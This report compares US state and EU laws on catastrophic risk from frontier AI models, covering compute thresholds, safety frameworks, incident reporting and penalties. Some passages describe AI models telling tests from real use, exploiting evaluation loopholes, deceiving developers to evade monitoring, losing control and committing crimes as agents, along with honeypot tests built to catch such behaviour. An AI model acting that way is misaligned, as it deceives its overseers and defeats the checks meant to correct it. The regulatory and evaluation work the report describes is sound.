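# Catastrophic-risk laws for frontier AI models in US states and nations, compared with the EU AI Act

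## What these laws regulate and the terms they use

Catastrophic-risk laws for AI place duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. They aim to reduce the risk that such a model contributes to mass death, very large economic damage or a loss of human control over AI. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains a chapter with much the same purpose. Much other AI legislation governs a particular use, such as hiring or medical advice, whereas these rules apply to the model's developer, often before anyone has decided what to use the model for.

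A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, computers run the function over trillions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. The three US state laws define a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes. Most of the laws' duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, a company that builds frontier models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

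The EU starts from a wider class, the *general-purpose AI model* or GPAI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. EU law presumes that a GPAI model poses *systemic risk* if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above that threshold or classify one below it as posing systemic risk.

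### Why the laws count computing operations

A company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the case for using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, as a stand-in for ability. A developer can estimate the total before training starts and knows it before release. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold keeps the burden on firms that can afford it.

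All this matters only if compute is related to ability. The main evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, the statistical pattern that models trained with more compute predict text better. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs are associated with lower prediction error. The research group Epoch AI also points to a link between training compute and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

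Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average performance over many tasks, but not performance on individual ones. Legislators worry most about a few specific skills, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a network. Developers can also improve a skill after the main training run with little extra compute. In one experiment that the study cites, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a mathematics test with about 2% more compute. Training methods also improve, so a given level of ability takes fewer operations over time, and it is now doubtful whether the thresholds still catch all the strongest models. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took under 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best proxy available before release. They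 would use it to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, rather than to mark a fixed level of danger, and would review the threshold regularly.

The American figure comes from President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that most state bills still take their threshold from that order, and that EU negotiators, who were working on their own rules at about the same time, also used it as a benchmark.

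### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate needs only two numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This formula appears in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

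Many current models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters work on any one token, and for these models only the active parameters belong in the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the figures for a real case. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

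6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

That is just short of the EU's line. Anyone who put all 1.6 trillion parameters into the formula by mistake would get 3.2 × 10^26 and place the model above the American threshold too. To reach that threshold honestly, a developer training on the same 33 trillion tokens would need a model roughly ten times as large in active parameters. With a hypothetical 510 billion, the sum is:

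6 × (510 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26

The formula's estimate for V4-Pro is too close to 10^25 to show reliably whether the model reaches it. The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. V4-Pro's estimate would need to be only about 3% higher to reach 10^25.

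Besides the main training run, the European Commission counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the computation a developer uses to generate its own private training data, including samples it discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Developers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, provided that they document their assumptions. With the additional computation included, V4-Pro may well exceed the threshold.

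All of these figures are total numbers of operations. The abbreviations are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, while FLOPS or FLOP/s usually means operations *per second*, a measure of how fast a chip runs. CSIS, for example, mistakenly describes the legal thresholds as operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, peaks at close to 10^15 operations per second, so reaching 10^26 per second would take about a hundred billion of them.

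The other standard way of estimating the total is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds they run and the share of peak speed they achieve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% of peak, an ordinary rate, a cluster of that size would pass 10^25 operations after about 18 days and 10^26 after about 177. A cluster half the size would need twice as long to reach the same totals, and the resulting model would have the same legal status.

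### The harms in view

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, groups the dangers in the US state laws under four heads in a July 2026 summary:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously
- murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting autonomously
- loss of control, in which a model evades the control of its developer or its users

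For weapons, the concern is uplift, meaning how much more a person could do with the model than without it. Companies were defining uplift before the state laws existed. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets from a model against the tools available in 2021. The evidence so far comes from tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

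There is more real-world evidence of AI use in cyberattacks. The same report cites security analyses by AI companies describing how criminals and state-associated groups used AI tools in their operations. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. CSIS reports that the White House, otherwise opposed to AI regulation, then briefly explored a government review of the most capable systems before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme in June.

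The list includes crimes because of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. An agent with access to email and a bank account could extort or steal, and it might do so without anyone asking it to. Loss of control is the broadest of the four and the hardest to test for. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

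The state laws also set a minimum scale of harm, defining a *catastrophic risk* as a risk that one incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act use the corresponding term *critical harm*. EU law sets no numerical threshold. It defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide that developers can sign to show compliance, adds harmful manipulation to the dangers they must examine.

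### Where the safety framework came from

Nearly every law relies on a *safety framework*, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Companies were already publishing these voluntarily before the laws. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published a framework that September. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so.

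The typical framework is a set of if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous capability, says how it will test for it, and lists the safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches that capability, such as tighter security around the model's weights (its trained parameters, which a thief could copy) or limits on what the public version will do. Beyond that, the documents vary a good deal. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks focus more on risks in particular domains than on catastrophe.

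A company can rewrite or ignore a voluntary policy with little legal risk. The state laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes a company's own commitments legally binding. But the company still largely chooses what the framework contains, so it can limit its obligations by promising less.

### Disclosure, mitigation and liability

Lawmakers have tried three legal techniques against these risks, and one statute can combine them.

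The state laws rely mainly on a duty to disclose, which requires a developer to tell the public or a regulator what it is doing about risk. A large frontier developer must publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, a *transparency report*. It must also report to the state any *critical safety incident*, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model.

The EU imposes a duty to assess and mitigate, which requires a developer to look for the danger and reduce it regardless of what it has promised. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report any *serious incident* to the AI Office. A developer that follows the Code also sends the Office a *Model Report* before it places a model on the market.

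A duty of care backed by liability sets only a general standard, usually reasonable care, and leaves courts to decide whether a developer met that standard and what the developer owes if it did not. California's SB 1047 would have applied this approach to frontier AI.

Suppose pre-release tests suggest that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent. Under a pure disclosure law, the company must publish an honest summary of the finding but may release the model unless its own framework forbids that. Under a duty to mitigate, it must first reduce the risk to a level it can defend to the regulator. A duty of care leaves the decision with the company, which may later have to justify it in court. US state legislatures have so far favored the lighter approach, disclosure. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became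 law.

### How the laws relate, and when they apply

US states may regulate AI developers unless federal law overrides state law, which is called *preemption*. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no frontier AI law that preempts state laws. The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state and covers any company that places a model on the EU market, so an American developer that sells in Europe has to comply with both US and EU rules.

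The dates below come from METR, CSIS, Erben and colleagues and the European Commission.

| Law | Passed | In force | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024 | Act: 1 August 2024; duties on model developers: 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026; models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Never |
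| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

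## California's SB 1047, the duty of care vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 would have legally required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, the California legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill changed substantially before it passed, and some of the best-known criticisms of it concern wording that Wiener later removed.

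### The bill as passed

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined critical harm as any of four things that a covered model causes or "materially enables":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
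- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill set no minimum number for "mass casualties." It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a model that repeated a chemistry textbook.

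SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, the same training run can fall below the cost threshold. On H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million and the bill would apply, but at $1.40 it would cost about $97 million and the bill would not apply. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to an earlier version of the bill because a competitor who trained a similar model six months later might escape regulation altogether.

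Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible for the modified copy. But because of faulty drafting, the definition of a "covered model derivative", read literally, included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That left out the cheap fine-tuning people use to strip a model's safeguards. The original developer would still have had to test for the risk of such changes before release.

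Before training the model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol, publishing a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or from using it internally except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

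The developer would have decided whether to release a model, without needing an agency's approval, and the Attorney General could have challenged that decision in court. The court would have weighed the quality of the protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

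Developers would also have needed an annual independent audit from January 2026. They would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The bill also set duties for operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's machines. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, thought it unreasonable to make operators predict customers' intentions. The rule applied only to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. The 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would have been well below this threshold, although they could pass 10^26 operations in about six months.

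The bill's main civil penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. It would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, which is small compared with a $500 million disaster. The Attorney General could also have sought court orders and damages, including punitive damages. Cluster operators and auditors would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation, and up to $10 million in total for related violations.

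### The case for the bill

In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), three prominent computer scientists and a Harvard law professor called SB 1047 the "bare minimum." They warned that models might help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons within years, and that companies had enormous incentives to neglect precautions. The bill required no license and imposed no strict liability (liability without fault). *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

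If that was true, the bill would have cost careful companies little and mattered most when a company under commercial pressure stopped being careful. The professors also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That is less convincing, since a company pays for audits and lawyers whether or not a catastrophe happens.

Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 and got many of them. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but said it was not certain.

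### Open-weight models and the shutdown requirement

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case against the bill in a commentary for *Fortune* (2024). She objected that it would make a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, which no developer can fully predict. She predicted that developers would become defensive, and that open-source software and academic research would suffer.

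The final text required less foresight than Li suggested, because the standard was reasonable care and the harm had to be catastrophic. The standard would still have been harder to meet for open-weight developers, who let anyone download a model's weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and repair safeguards after release. An open-weight developer can do none of this for copies that other people run, so it has to take almost all of its precautions before release. If tests had shown a dangerous ability that only removable safeguards held back, SB 1047 would probably have barred an open release while allowing a closed one.

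Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, accepted that drawback. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to place, Bengio (2024) pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography and that nobody could now withdraw. He wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide how much risk of this kind is acceptable.

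The argument over the "kill switch" was partly about drafting. Li feared that someone could remotely switch off models that others had downloaded and built on. The Assembly committee had said in June that the requirement applied only to models the developer controlled, but its own summary of the definition applied that limit only to modified copies, not to the original model. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, noticed the same gap in the July version. The final text closed the gap by defining a "full shutdown" as stopping training and all copies *controlled by the developer*. Downloaded copies would have kept running, which protected open-source users but also meant that the switch could not have stopped a dangerous open-weight model.

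The $100 million threshold applied to the compute cost of one model, not a company's funding. This weakens the case Andreessen Horowitz also made that the threshold would soon cover startups, since many had raised more than that. The firm's objection about fine-tuning was stronger, because the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning until the August amendments added the $10 million figure. The final text dropped two other provisions the firm had criticized in its letter, a perjury rule for safety certifications and a new agency called the Frontier Model Division.

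### Regulating models or uses

Many opponents thought the law should regulate what people do with AI instead of the models. Fortune (2024) reported their worry that developers could be liable for how customers deployed or modified a model. Andreessen Horowitz noted that making bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes.

Those criminal laws apply to the attacker, usually after the attack, and do not require the maker of the tool to take precautions. A rule about permitted uses would also do little to stop someone planning mass murder, or a model that does harm nobody asked for. Such rules work much better against problems such as biased decisions and deepfakes, and Li was right that SB 1047 did nothing about those.

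Other opponents, including OpenAI (2024), favored federal regulation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems with the bill after the August amendments. The bill's academic supporters would also have preferred a federal law but considered Congress gridlocked.

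### The veto

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only approach might be justified. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill disregarded whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

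Later events partly supported Newsom's objection to regulating models by size. The expert report that followed the veto noted that the compute needed for a given level of performance had declined, and gave DeepSeek's R1 model as an example. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro, trained with roughly 10^25 operations, would have fallen well outside the bill's initial definition. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million cost floor, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed exempt.

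Newsom's argument that small models could be as dangerous as frontier ones is a reason to cover more models, but his veto left models of all sizes without the bill's safeguards. He gave no example of such a small model. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

The complaint about basic functions is weaker. SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer of a model, so a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails would have had none. The setting in which a model is used is also a poor guide to the dangers the bill addressed. Someone seeking help with a pathogen may use an ordinary chatbot rather than a plainly high-risk system such as a hospital's diagnostic tool.

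### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

After the veto, the state convened a group of experts, including Li, to help develop "workable guardrails," according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. It reasoned that early rules may rest on weak evidence and turn out useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave it too late to prevent harm, so it favored policies that produce evidence.

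The report's first recommendation was transparency about training data, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and effects after release. It cited a 2024 index on which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on the world.

Because companies' disclosures may be incomplete or wrong, the group also wanted outsiders to check them. Many companies' terms of service discouraged independent safety testing, so the group supported legal protection for good-faith researchers, similar to what security researchers have. It suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to contractors and cover reports of dangerous conduct that breaks a company's safety policy but no law.

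The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable harms so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones. It acknowledged that even mandatory systems can miss many cases, as research on adverse vaccine reactions has found.

The group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It said training compute could serve as a first filter but should not be the only test. It said risk evaluations and a model's actual impact would match the purpose of the law better but are harder to measure. The group also warned against generic tests of company size, since small firms can build influential models. The state laws have nonetheless combined compute with a revenue test.

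Evidence of danger grew while the group was writing. The final report noted that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one study. But the report set no standard for what a developer must do when its own tests show that a model is dangerous. SB 1047 would have banned the developer from releasing such a model.

### What came back

SB 53, Wiener's next bill, kept the published safety protocol, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It left out the general duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the customer checks.

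According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments proposed in July 2025 included a weaker version of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but would not have had to keep that ability. The amendments would also have introduced annual audits from 2030. The enacted law has neither provision, though Illinois has since made audits mandatory. SB 1047's release ban reappeared in the first version of New York's RAISE Act, and its duty of care reappeared in a 2026 draft bill in the US Senate.

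## California's SB 53, in force since January 2026

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state law on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The main rules are in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of California's Business and Professions Code, and the whistleblower rules start at section 1107 of the Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text. The Act mainly requires large developers to write down how they manage severe risks, publish the document and follow it.

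### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the Act's duties depend on the term *catastrophic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk, both "foreseeable" and "material," that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk can arise while the developer is building, storing, using or releasing the model. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few things listed in the definition.

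The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material." In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. The Act sets no probability threshold, so a developer has to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is material. Because the definition includes development, storage and use, it covers risks from a model that the company runs only on its own servers and the risk that someone steals a copy of a model.

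A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only or main cause. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is responsible for the deaths, but a model that solved the hardest step in making it would probably have contributed materially, while one that only corrected the spelling in the terrorist's notes would not. A separate exclusion applies the same test to models used in combination with other software.

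The threshold of "more than 50" seems to count deaths and serious injuries together. It does not combine casualties with property damage, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. Without that exclusion, a hack that did little direct damage but reduced the victim's market value by a billion dollars might have qualified. The Act does not mention lost sales or the cost of repairing computer systems, so courts would have to decide whether those count.

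The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over many small events. If AI agents committed 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. However, the Act does not define "incident", so a court might treat a coordinated campaign as one.

The list of conduct has three entries:

- giving someone expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
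- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or its user

The condition about human oversight excludes many cases. If a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the model is supervised, so the attack may not qualify however many people die. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack. The entry on evading control does not require a crime, but the harm must still be large enough to qualify.

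The Act also excludes information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion fits the advice of the governor's expert group, which wanted lawmakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. The last exclusion is for lawful activity by the federal government, presumably including military use.

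### Who has to comply

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The wording leaves unclear whether a small firm that fine-tunes another company's very large model must count the original run as its own.

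The Act classifies a frontier developer as *large* based on its revenue in the previous calendar year combined with that of its affiliates, such as a parent company. A small laboratory inside a technology giant therefore counts as large. Investment is not revenue, so an independent start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing does not qualify.

| Duty or consequence | Applies to |
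|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers |
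| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Make no false statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers |
| Do not silence or punish protected employees | All frontier developers |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers |
| Civil penalties under the Act | Large frontier developers |

A smaller frontier developer that ignored the deadline for reporting an incident would break the law but face no fine under the Act, because its penalty clause applies only to large developers.

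### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
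- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

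The Act sets no standard for what the developer must say on any of these topics. It does not specify a capability at which a company must stop, or a minimum number of outside tests. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, interpreted it as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

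A developer must comply with its own framework, so the exact wording matters. For example, a framework might require outside experts to test the safeguards on any model that could help novices make a nerve agent before the company releases it. If the company released such a model without those tests, it would break the law, and the Attorney General could sue even if the model harmed nobody. If the framework required the company only to "consider" outside tests, the same release might be lawful.

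A company can also change the promises in its framework, which it must review at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification. The Act sets no standard for the justification, and no agency has to approve the change. The text also leaves unclear whether a company could weaken a promise privately, release a model under the new terms and publish the change three weeks later. The duty to comply with a *published* framework suggests that it could not, but the company could argue that the 30-day allowance permits it.

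### Reports at release and reports on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can include all this in its *system card*, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

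A developer may publish the report at the same time as the model, so nobody outside the company needs to see it beforehand. The developer must publish a report only if it makes the model available to a third party for use or modification. It doesn't have to if it keeps the model to itself or shares it mainly so that a third party can evaluate it or help develop it.

For models used internally, large developers instead send summaries of their risk assessments to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They do this every three months by default, but may choose "another reasonable schedule" if they tell the office in writing. The summaries are confidential. An earlier draft of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public.

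Companies often use their strongest models internally well before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic was using an early version internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. A developer on a three-month reporting schedule could start using such a model and announce it between two reports. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

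The guide also suggests what a useful report would contain, since the Act leaves that to developers. It separates misbehavior by the model from misuse by employees, and recommends evidence of means, motive and opportunity for each. For a misbehaving model, evidence of means would include its scores on software engineering and AI research tasks. Evidence of motive would include its behavior in "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to break the rules. Evidence of opportunity would cover which systems the model can reach and how closely the company watches it. A company could send Cal OES much less than this and still comply with the Act.

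### Critical safety incidents

The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

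Only the last kind of incident on the list can occur without harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would have no duty under this list to report the theft. An earlier draft had a wider incident list, but late amendments limited some entries to events that cause harm.

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. The report gives the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use. Business groups objected that a company might not know all the facts in time, but the Act lets developers file an amended report later.

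If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee's example was a developer that finds its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. Read literally, though, the rule applies only to what already counts as a critical safety incident, and a weapon that nobody has used yet may not meet any of the four descriptions of one.

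Members of the public can also report incidents through the online portal that developers use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but may choose which public reports to review. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the reports without company names, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

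The Act also allows a federal standard to replace the state's incident reporting rules. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict and it is intended to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, even if that standard does not require sending anything to California. If the developer fails to meet the standard, it violates the California Act. California could therefore enforce voluntary federal guidance against a developer that chose to follow it. The developer would still need a framework and transparency reports, since the federal standard replaces only the incident reporting rules.

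### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban also applies outside the documents the Act requires, so a careless claim in a blog post or an interview might break it.

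Developers may redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies, and SB 53 does not, although the duty to keep the originals would help the state if it later sued.

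### Whistleblowers

The Act gives the strongest protection to *covered employees*, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent these reports. Employees are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause for their belief.

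If a covered employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to each person who reports one, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

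Late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although the governor's expert group had suggested that protection might extend to them. Outside testers who try to break a model's safeguards therefore have no protection under these provisions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the narrow eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects the company's other employees when they report a violation of the Act, which now includes breaking a published framework, so "illusion" is too strong for them. An engineer who sees a serious danger that breaks no law or promise has less protection, and contractors have even less.

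Business groups, by contrast, argued that existing law was enough and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a standard for research, where people often disagree about what is risky.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a banned statement
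- fails to report an incident
- fails to follow its own framework

The enacted law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Some secondary accounts give a higher figure. The United States Studies Centre (USSC), for example, puts the maximum at $10 million for repeated violations. An earlier draft had a $10 million maximum.

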